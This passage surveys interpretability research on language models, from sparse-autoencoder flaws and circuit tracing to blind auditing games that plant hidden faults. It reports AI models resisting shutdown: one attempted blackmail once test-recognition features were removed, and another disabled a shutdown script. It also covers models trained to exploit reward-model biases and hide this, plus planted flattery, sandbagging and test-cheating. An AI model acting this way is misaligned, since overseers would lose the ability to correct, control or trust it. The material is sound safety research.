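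### Defects that remain in larger dictionaries

The smallest of the three dictionaries had one feature for San Francisco. The next had two and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. Researchers call this feature splitting. Because of it, the number of features does not show how many concepts a dictionary covers, and some of the added features in a larger dictionary can be narrower versions of features in a smaller one.

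Splitting becomes more harmful when a narrow feature replaces a broad one on inputs where both should be active. Chanin and colleagues named this absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). Among features for the first letter of a word, they found one for words starting with S that stayed inactive on "short", which had its own feature. Absorption happens because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are two directions at right angles, each present at strength 1. A dictionary that activates a separate feature for each incurs a penalty of 2λ. One that stores their sum as a single direction for "short" needs one activation of √2, which reduces the penalty to 1.41λ with the same reconstruction. Whenever one property always implies another, training therefore favors leaving out the broader one when the narrower one is present. Chanin and colleagues checked hundreds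 of autoencoders and concluded that changing their size or sparsity would not be enough to prevent absorption.

The Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023 had a gap. It was inactive on the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature was active instead. That gap is harmless in a detector for Arabic, but a feature labelled "deception" with the same kind of gap could miss one form of deception because that form is common enough to have its own feature.

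The features in a dictionary also depend on the randomness in its training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on Meta's Llama 3 8B and changed only the random starting weights. The runs shared about 30 per cent of their features. Bricken and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result. They found an Arabic feature in each of two language models, and the activations of the two features had a correlation of 0.91. But they had chosen features that were easy to analyse, and Arabic script is very easy to distinguish from other text. If most features change from run to run, it is hard to argue that the dictionary lists the model's own parts, although several different dictionaries could still be useful descriptions of the model.

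Some of what the dictionaries leave unexplained has structure. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that larger autoencoders mostly failed on the same passages as smaller ones. A linear formula could predict about half of the error from the activations, and the other half seemed to contain fewer undiscovered features. Earlier in 2024, Wes Gurnee had reported that autoencoder errors changed a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. A larger dictionary reduces the error, but some of what remains may have a form that no list of separate directions captures well.

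### From features to circuits

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues), published by Anthropic in March 2025, describes a method for tracing how features affect one another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues), published the same month, applies the method to Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method uses transcoders, which imitate a neuron block instead of rebuilding a single set of activations. In Anthropic's version, a feature in one layer can contribute to the outputs of its own block and all later ones, which shortens the chains of features a researcher has to follow.

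For a single prompt, the method builds an attribution graph as follows:

1. The researchers replace the model's neuron blocks with the transcoder.
2. At every layer and token they add an error term, equal to the real block's output minus the transcoder's. The patched model then gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
3. They hold the attention weights at the values they had on this prompt. The input to each feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms.
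4. They draw each contribution as an edge, continue to the output token, and prune the parts that matter least.

An edge is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the weight connecting it to the later feature. If the activation is 2.0 and the weight is 0.75, the edge is 1.5. If the later feature's total input is 2.0 and the other 0.5 comes from error terms, a quarter of its input on this prompt is unexplained.

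One prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and gave the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph indicated that the model already represented possible rhymes before it wrote the second line, rather than looking for one only at the end. At the line break, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for the words "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" feature then contributed to the choice of both "like" and the last word.

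The researchers tested this in the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they also injected a "green" feature, it wrote a different line that led naturally to "green". In a sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with the injected word about 70 per cent of the time. These interventions matter because the graph describes the transcoder, which could have learned a different way from the original model to produce the same output.

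Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic adds that even a successful graph captures only a fraction of the computation, and that a graph for a prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours to understand. The replacement model is much less accurate without the error terms. In a test on an 18-layer model, it chose the same next token as the original on about half the prompts. The method also takes the attention weights as given, so it can show that a head carried information from an earlier word to a later one, but not why the head attended to the earlier word. A follow-up from July 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, began to explain this.

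A success rate of one quarter is remarkable for a commercial model, given that the best earlier circuits each took months to work out. However, the researchers chose the prompts and judged the results themselves.

### Other ways to divide a model

If dictionaries of activations have persistent faults, researchers could divide the weights instead. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) splits a network's weights into components that must add up to the original weights. It looks for simple components and tries to minimise the number the network needs on any one input. A revised method, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), trains a second network to estimate, from 0 to 1, how necessary each component is on each input. It then shrinks the components by random amounts, but never below that estimate, and requires the output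 to stay the same. For example, a component rated 0.6 keeps at least 60 per cent of its strength, and one rated 0 can be removed entirely.

Because the components sum to the real weights, this approach does not leave the reconstruction error that dictionaries do. Researchers could still fail to understand the components, so any gap in the explanation would be in the components' labels. In those two papers, the methods recovered mechanisms that were already known in toy networks, so the results give little evidence about cost or accuracy in a commercial model.

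Researchers who study the geometry of features question the assumption that models represent each concept as a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels and colleagues found that two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, represent the days of the week in a circle. By intervening on this circle, they showed that the models used it to work out answers such as the day two days after Monday, much as the small networks used circles for clock arithmetic.

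Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic describe a more elaborate case in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025). To break lines of text at a fixed width, Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks how many characters the current line contains. The counts lie in order along a curve in activation space, and attention heads rotate the curve so that the model can compare the current count with the width. A dictionary represents the curve as a series of overlapping features, each active over a range of counts. These features can be traced in a graph, but a reader who had only the list would see a dozen separate counting features instead of one curve. Curves like this may also partly explain feature splitting, since a larger dictionary can always cut a curve into shorter pieces.

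### Representations that a model can put into words

In 2026 Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, narrowed the target. They looked for the part of a model's activations that it is ready to turn into words, now or later in the text, and asked what else that part does. Their tool was the Jacobian lens, which for each layer averages the effect of a small change in the running state:

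*J* = average of ∂*h*(final, *t'*) / ∂*h*(layer, *t*)

where *h*(layer, *t*) is the running state at that layer and token *t*, and *h*(final, *t'*) is the state after the last layer at the same token or a later one. On one prompt that effect would reflect whatever the model happened to be doing there, so they averaged over 1,000 prompts to isolate the general tendency. Applying *J* to a state, and then the model's usual final step, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.

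This gives each token a direction at each layer. Around 25 of these directions are typically active at once in the middle layers. "J-space" is the researchers' term for the set of states that can be built from a few of these directions. It never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations.

They tested its role by swapping two concepts while leaving the rest of the state alone. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts like this, a swap produced the answer matching the new concept 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers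 than swaps of the answer, so the two were separate steps. This is evidence against the trivial explanation that the "spider" direction already contained a little of the answer "8".

The lens also found rhymes before they appeared in the text. After "The soldier marched into the night", it showed "fight" at the start of the next line, which ended in "coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. This result agrees with the attribution graph of the carrot couplet, and obtaining it did not require a dictionary of millions of features.

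In another experiment, the researchers built a representation of each unspoken concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply it. They then split it into the part inside the J-space, which typically held 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and the rest. On 90 prompts, swapping the part inside the J-space changed the answer as predicted 61 per cent of the time. Swapping the rest did so 28 per cent of the time, and only 6 per cent when they stopped it from affecting the J-space. Explained variance can therefore be a poor measure of an explanation, since a dictionary could explain 85 per cent of the variance in such a representation and miss most of what matters for the answer.

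The J-space accounts for only part of what the model does. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while the model read a question about a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The lens also showed no numbers while the model was breaking lines at the right width, although the earlier study had found that the model represents the character count along a curve. Suppressing the J-space nearly eliminated two-step reasoning but hardly affected tasks like judging whether a review is positive.

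Safety researchers most want to read what a model represents internally but does not write. In a staged scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" before the model had answered. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for those and related words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, and the share in which it said the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent. Some of its good behaviour therefore depended on recognising the test, though it still did not attempt blackmail in the other 167 runs. Gurnee and colleagues accept that a well-practised kind of misbehaviour might bypass the J-space, as continuing text in Spanish does.

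The lens is also limited to concepts that fit in one token. It lists them without showing how they relate, and some of its readings make no sense. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which is a useful check on the method but far from a replication of the main experiments.

### A share of what?

Within one model, larger dictionaries gave better reconstructions and included rarer concepts. Each gain also took more computation than the last, since the training loss of Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries fell roughly as a power of the computation. On such a curve, if ten times the computation halves the loss, halving it again takes a hundred times the original amount. This fits the expectation that any single method has diminishing returns. New methods have done better by changing the task. Attribution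 graphs explain one prompt at a time, and the Jacobian lens reads a small part of the model's state that matters a lot for reasoning.

Researchers cannot tell whether the explained share has risen from one generation of models to the next, because they changed their measures along with their tools. Each measure is also a share of a different total, and each can improve without anyone understanding the model better.

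| Measure | Share of what | How it can rise without more understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | All variation in the activations studied | The dictionary adds features that nobody can label |
| Prediction recovered | The accuracy that those activations provide | Common text improves while rare behaviour stays unexplained |
| Concepts with a feature | A list that researchers wrote | They list more common concepts |
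| Prompts with a satisfying graph | The prompts that researchers tried | They try easier prompts |

Bricken and colleagues searched at length for a single measure of a dictionary's quality. They tried the total information needed to describe the dictionary and the activations together, which should be lowest for the best explanation, but it did not track how interpretable the features were. They instead used a mix of scores and reading features by hand. Templeton and colleagues had the same difficulty at a larger scale, because nobody knows the correct features of a real model and the training loss is only a proxy for how well a dictionary captures them.

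Researchers would need to agree on a unit before they could agree on a measure, and work since 2024 has made the unit harder to settle. For example, they can describe Claude 3.5 Haiku's representation of the character count geometrically, as a single curve, or as a family of features in a dictionary. The Jacobian lens shows no sign of the count until someone asks the model for it.

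## Comparisons with simpler methods

Researchers can avoid the argument over how much of a model a tool explains by testing the tool on a task with a right answer and checking whether a simpler method does as well. Since the start of 2025, sparse autoencoders have done worse than simpler methods in several large comparisons of this kind. Partly because of these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its strategy. Other researchers now dispute whether outperforming a baseline is the right test for work that aims at understanding.

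### Detecting a property that has a name

Probing looked like a good use for autoencoders. An ordinary probe uses thousands of activations at once, so it can easily fit coincidences in its training examples. A probe that uses only a few features, each standing for a recognisable concept, should be less prone to this.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page. They took the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, at the last token of each text. For the autoencoder probe, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between "yes" and "no" examples and trained a simple classifier on them. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression, which computes a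 weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a probability.

An engineer does not know in advance which probe will work best, so for each task the researchers chose the probe that did best on validation data and scored it on fresh test data. They did this once with only the baselines available and once with the autoencoder probes added. Adding probes can lower the test score. For example, if a baseline scores 0.90 on validation and 0.89 on the test, while an autoencoder probe scores 0.91 and 0.87, the engineer would pick the autoencoder probe and score 0.02 lower on the test.

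With plenty of balanced data, an autoencoder probe won the validation round on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding these probes slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers had expected little benefit under such easy conditions, so they tried four harder ones:

- They cut the training set to as few as two examples.
- They made one answer much rarer than the other, down to 5 per cent of examples.
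- They flipped up to half of the training labels at random.
- They changed the test texts, for example by translating them into another language.

The autoencoder probes gave no meaningful average improvement under any of these conditions, and they often did worse than logistic regression on the changed texts. In one failure that shows why, a feature for the phrase "living room" separated English sentences with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but scored 0.64 on French sentences. The feature had seemed to represent a concept, but it was tied to English and was not active on the French phrase at all.

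An earlier Anthropic study had reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a weak baseline could produce such a result. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, the autoencoder probes won 2.2 per cent of the time. When the autoencoder probes could use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, as in the Anthropic study, but the baseline still used only the last token, they won on 19.6 per cent of 60 datasets. The figure fell to 8.7 per cent once the researchers added a baseline that learned which tokens to attend to. In *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they report that promising results kept disappearing when they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

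They also compared eight autoencoder designs from 2023 and 2024. The newer ones did slightly better as probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. If improvements in autoencoder design were building on each other, two years of them should have produced a clearer gain in probing.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that autoencoder probes had again done worse than ordinary ones, this time on a task closer to safety. The probes had to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including messages with jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get a model past its safety training. To see whether the probes would generalise, the team tested them on jailbreaks that had not been in the training data. The ordinary probes did better and needed little computation. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a set of notes on the study, reports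 that the ordinary probes performed nearly perfectly, so the autoencoder probes could hardly have beaten them, though they could have matched them. The team cut back its basic research on autoencoders as a result.

### Steering, and a partial rebuttal

Steering is more demanding than probing because a feature has to change what the model writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on both tasks, using 500 concepts and two layers in each of two sizes of Gemma 2. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples, half of which showed the concept.

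One of the baselines needs only subtraction:

direction = average activations on texts with the concept − average activations on texts without it

The researchers detect the concept by measuring how far a token's activations point in this direction, and steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations.

Another language model rated each steered reply from 0 to 2 on three questions: whether it was fluent, whether it followed the user's instruction, and whether it included the concept. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

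score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

A reply rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a reply with a zero on any question scores 0. These are the averages across models and layers:

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
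| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

If every successful reply scored 1.5, prompting would have succeeded on about 60 per cent of attempts and the autoencoder on 11 per cent. The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering, so a direction that can be used to detect a concept won't necessarily steer the model towards it.

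The detection scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Counting words did far better than the autoencoder feature chosen by its label, which suggests that many of the concepts were easy to spot from vocabulary alone. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose a feature instead, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so many autoencoders contained a usable feature that was missed when choosing by label. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of feature descriptions written by language models, and Wu and colleagues accept that shallow labels explain part of the poor result.

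In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) examined the labels further. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features that were active mainly on posts with a given tag. After filtering, they kept the 50 best matches between features and tags. Steering with these features came close to the LoRA score from AxBench on several forums but still scored below prompting.

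This shows that autoencoders contain features that steer well, and that AxBench's scores partly reflected bad labels. But Jørgensen and Hansen chose the concepts by how well a feature matched them, so the result doesn't show that an engineer could find a good feature for any concept she needed. The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because they took LoRA's score from AxBench's harder list of concepts. Prompting scored higher on their simpler list, and LoRA might have too. They describe steering with features as a form of "controlled damage" to a model, more useful for checking labels than for products.

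### Autoencoders on random networks

A tool could do worse than simpler methods in these comparisons and still accurately show what a model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using the kind of test that Adebayo and colleagues had applied to saliency maps. They trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers.

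They then had a language model write a label for each of 100 features per autoencoder. To score a label, they marked tokens in a text and asked the language model whether those were the tokens that activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control in which each word got fresh random numbers every time it appeared scored near chance, so the scoring method could detect complete nonsense.

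The likely reason is that a random network still passes on which word it has received. An autoencoder can then find a feature for "bank", and a language model can label it correctly, even though the network has learned nothing about banks. Bricken and colleagues had found that such scores did separate trained from random networks, but in a one-layer model. Heap and colleagues also saw a clearer gap in their smallest models, so the check was less informative in larger models, where people most need it.

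Another measurement, of how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, did distinguish the trained networks from the random ones. The spread grew in later layers of the trained networks, as expected if features become more abstract, whereas features in the random networks still activated on only one or a few tokens.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, turned the test round. They kept the language model as it was and restricted what the autoencoder could learn. One version had random feature directions that never changed. Another had a fixed random encoder, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each feature. In a third, the directions could move during training but had to stay close to their random starting points. The main comparison, on Gemma 2 2B, came out like this:

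| Measure, from 0 to 1 | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing a fact by changing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third version could learn a good deal, so "random" is too strong a word for it. Its directions could turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a target at right angles to the starting point. Two random directions in that model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. But for one widely used design, the versions with completely fixed parts were also competitive.

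Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 present at a time, and gave the autoencoders a dictionary of the same size. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features per input, found 43 per cent. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 per cent of the variance, but this experiment shows that a dictionary can reach that figure while missing most of the features it should contain.

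These results cast more doubt on labelling scores and the share of variance explained than on autoencoder findings in general. The experiments that changed the last word of a planned line do not have this weakness, because a random network cannot write a rhyming couplet. Anyone who cites either measure should now also report its value for a random network.

### Finding what nobody has named

In every comparison that autoencoders lost, researchers had specified the property beforehand, and the baselines needed labelled examples of it. Autoencoders need no labelled examples, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their supervised methods work only for concepts known in advance. This difference matters because safety researchers worry most about faults that nobody has thought to look for.

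The DeepMind team reached much the same view, that autoencoders are powerful tools for discovering unexpected things inside a model, but researchers who already know what they are looking for do better to build a dataset. Its examples of such discoveries include features that track whether a model knows facts about a person or thing. It also mentions one case where autoencoders apparently won on a property chosen in advance, the detection of personal information, though the baseline did better when the text was only in English.

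Kantamneni and colleagues made two discoveries of this sort. One feature for ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not, and many of the disputed sentences turned out to be ungrammatical. Votes by three language models on 1,000 of the sentences contradicted a quarter of the labels. In a dataset of human and AI writing, another feature was active mostly on punctuation, and the researchers realised that the AI texts ended with a full stop more often, so a detector could have scored well by checking only for a final full stop.

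The researchers later reached both findings using logistic regression, and they count this against autoencoders. A reasonable objection is that they already knew what to look for when they ran it. A fairer test would give one team the autoencoder and another logistic regression, without telling either team what was wrong with the data.

Bad labels also make features harder to find. The best single feature for recognising places in Italy scored 0.989, but its automatic label described names of researchers and scientific authors. Anyone searching the catalogue for "Italy" would have missed it. A mislabelled feature for a dangerous tendency would be just as hard to find.

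### The pragmatic strategy

In December 2025 the DeepMind team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now starts from a problem that matters for making advanced AI safe and chooses a proxy task, which researchers can measure on today's models to judge whether they are getting closer to solving that problem. The team tries simple methods first, such as prompting, probes and reading the chain of thought, and develops new ones only if those fail.

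The team's main evidence is its own experience. It spent much of 2024 on autoencoders, tracking their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but could not tell how much a smaller error mattered. It learned more by testing its prediction that sparse probes would generalise better, and found that they mostly did not.

A study of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how well the strategy can work. The model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations. But the explanation may not apply to other systems, because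 another group found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted shutdown after a similar change.

A method can succeed on the proxy and fail on the real problem. The team gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit statements such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test full of such statements but miss a model that deceives without writing them down. Barez and colleagues list how faithfully proxies represent the real problem among the field's open problems. The team recommends that researchers keep trying to break their own proxies and replace those that stop tracking the goal, but this helps only with failures that someone can imagine.

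### The ambitious strategy

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse models, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that researchers have made steady progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits, and that knowing a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on. The case for the ambitious strategy runs:

1. A proxy task covers only the faults that its designers thought of.
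2. A method chosen for its score on that task may fail on a different fault or a new kind of model.
3. A correct account of how a network works applies to any fault that arises from the same mechanisms.
4. Researchers should therefore pursue full understanding, even if cheaper methods win on today's tasks.

The weak point is the third step, which needs an account that people may be unable to get. A reply to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* objects, much as Hendrycks and Hiscott do, that no human mind can hold all the detail in an AI system. It suggests a weaker goal: a person should be able to answer any particular question about the system, given enough time. That goal is more plausible, and it would be enough for most safety work. But it also reduces the difference between the two camps, because someone must still decide which questions to ask.

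Christopher Potts, one of the researchers behind AxBench, is on the ambitious side of this debate. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because people designed them and can inspect them completely, and he notes that biologists have not given up. Full access is a real advantage, but biologists have had centuries to study living things, while neural networks change substantially every few months.

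The ambitious side's case would be much stronger if researchers used a mechanism they had found to predict a failure that nobody had tested for, and a second team with the same time but only simple methods missed it. The prediction that Wang and colleagues drew from the indirect-object circuit doesn't meet this standard because, by their own account, someone could have found the trick without the circuit. The pragmatic side would gain most if methods that did well on proxy tasks also caught kinds of faults absent from those tasks, in models built years later. Its case would be seriously weakened if probes with excellent scores began missing new forms of deception that circuit analysis caught.

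### Whether baselines select against understanding

Some critics think the pragmatic strategy's design is unfair to interpretability. They argue that studying a model's internals takes more work than prompting it, but both get the same score for the same result. In their view, projects that don't beat the baseline are dropped even if researchers learned something from them, so over time the field would fill up with methods that improve scores, whether or not anyone understands why they work.

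AxBench provides some support for this. The paper also introduced ReFT-r1, which steers more than twice as well on the benchmark as the difference between averages. But ReFT-r1 learns a direction from labelled examples of a concept that people have already chosen, and it reveals little about what else the model represents.

The DeepMind team's best reply is that a proxy task can test understanding. Researchers can state what their explanation predicts and then check it, or try to uncover a goal that colleagues have hidden in a model. Also, without baselines, researchers spent more than a year improving reconstruction scores that a partly random autoencoder can nearly match.

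Critics also argue that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and that a rule demanding results within weeks would have stopped them. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest advances, and its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. But they claim that interpretability researchers already prefer such work and do too much of it. The historical examples are hard to weigh because people forget the many curious scientists whose ideas led nowhere.

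Funders could support a few projects that had lost to a baseline and check on them after three years. If several had produced methods that beat the baseline by then, it would mean that early comparisons discard good research. The closest thing to such a check so far is the history of the eight autoencoder designs, where later versions brought only a slight and uncertain gain.

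## Blind tests on models with planted faults

If engineers search a commercial model for hidden faults and find three, they can't tell how many they missed. A blind test removes that uncertainty. One team trains a fault into a model, other people look for it without knowing what it is, and the first team checks their answers. The share of faults they find over many models is a detection rate, which anyone would need before calling a tool reliable. Blind tests come closer to measuring this rate than anything else in the field.

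Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, ran an early test of this kind on an image classifier. They retrained it so that 12 triggers caused wrong labels. A smiley-face sticker made it label any picture a bullfrog, and a fork in the photograph often made it choose "cicada". Nine tools then generated images meant to reveal the triggers. For each tool, 100 people looked at its images and tried to pick each trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time, and no single tool raised their success rate above 50 per cent. Real debugging is harder because there is no list of options to choose from. Casper and colleagues also tried 16 saliency methods on pictures that already contained a trigger, and most were barely better than an edge detector, if at all.

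### The auditing game of 2025

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the test on a language model with a hidden objective. Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores answers, and a chatbot can learn to exploit the reward model's biases. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team planted this fault. They first trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. For example, reward models were said to give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The team then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this.

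*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the model found its hidden objective. With only four teams, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19 to 99 per cent.

In the original auditing game, two ways of prompting the model sometimes revealed something about reward-model biases, according to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). When the researchers had the model write the user's next message instead of its own, 1.2 per cent of the samples did so. When they had it continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4 per cent did.

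It is harder to say how much interpretability contributed, because the tools overlapped with searches of the training data. People can't replay a game once they know the answer, so Anthropic researchers had AI agents play it many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent won 13 per cent of the time, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to winning. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that those agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the faulty model, including the invented documents, and failed with one trained without those documents. The autoencoder may therefore have worked largely as another way of searching the data. In a later version of the game, agents that could search only the early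 training data often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once, whereas a fault that arises by accident may have no document describing it.

### AuditBench

Comparing tools takes more than one faulty model, so for AuditBench Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models by retraining Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 behaviours. Some always flatter the user, while others quietly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions or write code that cheats to pass impossible tests. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations that showed it or with 40,000 invented documents that described it. They also trained the models to hide the behaviour, using two methods. The milder method trained the model on evasive answers to probing questions, and the harsher method also penalised confessions.

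An AI agent investigated each model and then submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if another language model judged that any of the ten matched the planted behaviour. The agent could always chat with the model, and the researchers gave it one extra tool at a time. These are some of the overall success rates:

| Extra tool | Uses internals? | Success, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with varied prompts | No | 58.0 |
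| Writing the user's turn, with varied prompts | No | 53.2 |
| Dictating the start of the model's answer, with varied prompts | No | 51.6 |
| None | No | 35.5 |
| Summaries of conversations by another auditing agent | No | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3 |

In the top three rows, a helper model wrote many different prompts for the agent. Without that help, the same techniques scored about 35 per cent, no better than plain chat. Honesty steering made the results worse because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

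The researchers tested five tools that read or change activations, and their value depended on how the fault had been trained in. On models that learned from documents and had the milder concealment training, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. After the harsher training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. The best chat-based tool found about 85 per cent of the behaviours planted with documents, which implies that it found only about 31 per cent of those planted with conversations. On the hardest group, models that learned from conversations and had the harsher concealment training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

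A tool may score low partly because the agent uses it badly. In one model that faked its way past tests, a sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which were a direct clue to the behaviour. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and never found it. This partly excuses the autoencoder's low score, but a company would also need an investigator who could use the tool. Chat doesn't always work either. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another 2025 game, by Taylor and colleagues, in which testers who could only query the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed on tests.

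### How wide the uncertainty is

The AuditBench agent made 16 attempts per model with each tool, or 896 attempts over the 56 models. If the attempts were independent, the 95 per cent margin on the best tool's 58 per cent would be

1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / 896) = 0.032

or about 3 percentage points either way. But 64 of those attempts share each behaviour, and attempts on the same behaviour tend to succeed or fail together. With plain chat, the agent found the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 attempts and deference to users in 17 of 64.

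In the extreme case, an agent would either always or never find a given behaviour, so the study would amount to 14 trials with about 8 successes, and the 95 per cent interval would run from 29 to 82 per cent. The real uncertainty about a new kind of fault lies between these two calculations, probably closer to the wider one. To narrow it, the researchers would need more kinds of fault, because more attempts on the same models would hardly help. Comparisons between tools are more reliable than the rates, because every tool was tested on the same 56 models.

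### Activation oracles

Activation oracles are activation verbalisers that researchers train to answer any question about a model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt and add the activations at those positions, early in its layers:

*h'* = *h* + |*h*| × *v* / |*v*|

Here *h* is the oracle's own state at a placeholder, *v* is the activation from the model under study, and the bars mean length. The scaling gives every inserted activation the same length as the state it is added to. If *h* is (3, 4) and *v* is (0, 2), their lengths are 5 and 2, so *v* is scaled to (0, 5) and the new state is (3, 9).

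The researchers trained oracles on about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about the instructions a chatbot had received, such as what tone it should take
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive
- predicting up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations

They then tested the oracles on models trained to conceal information. In one set, each model gives hints about a word that it has learned never to say. The oracles named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier tool that reads internals. In another set, the models follow a coded instruction without revealing it, and the oracles scored 59 per cent to the best such tool's 52. The oracles matched or beat the best chat-based method on two of the three kinds of secret. None of the oracles had been given activations from a retrained model before.

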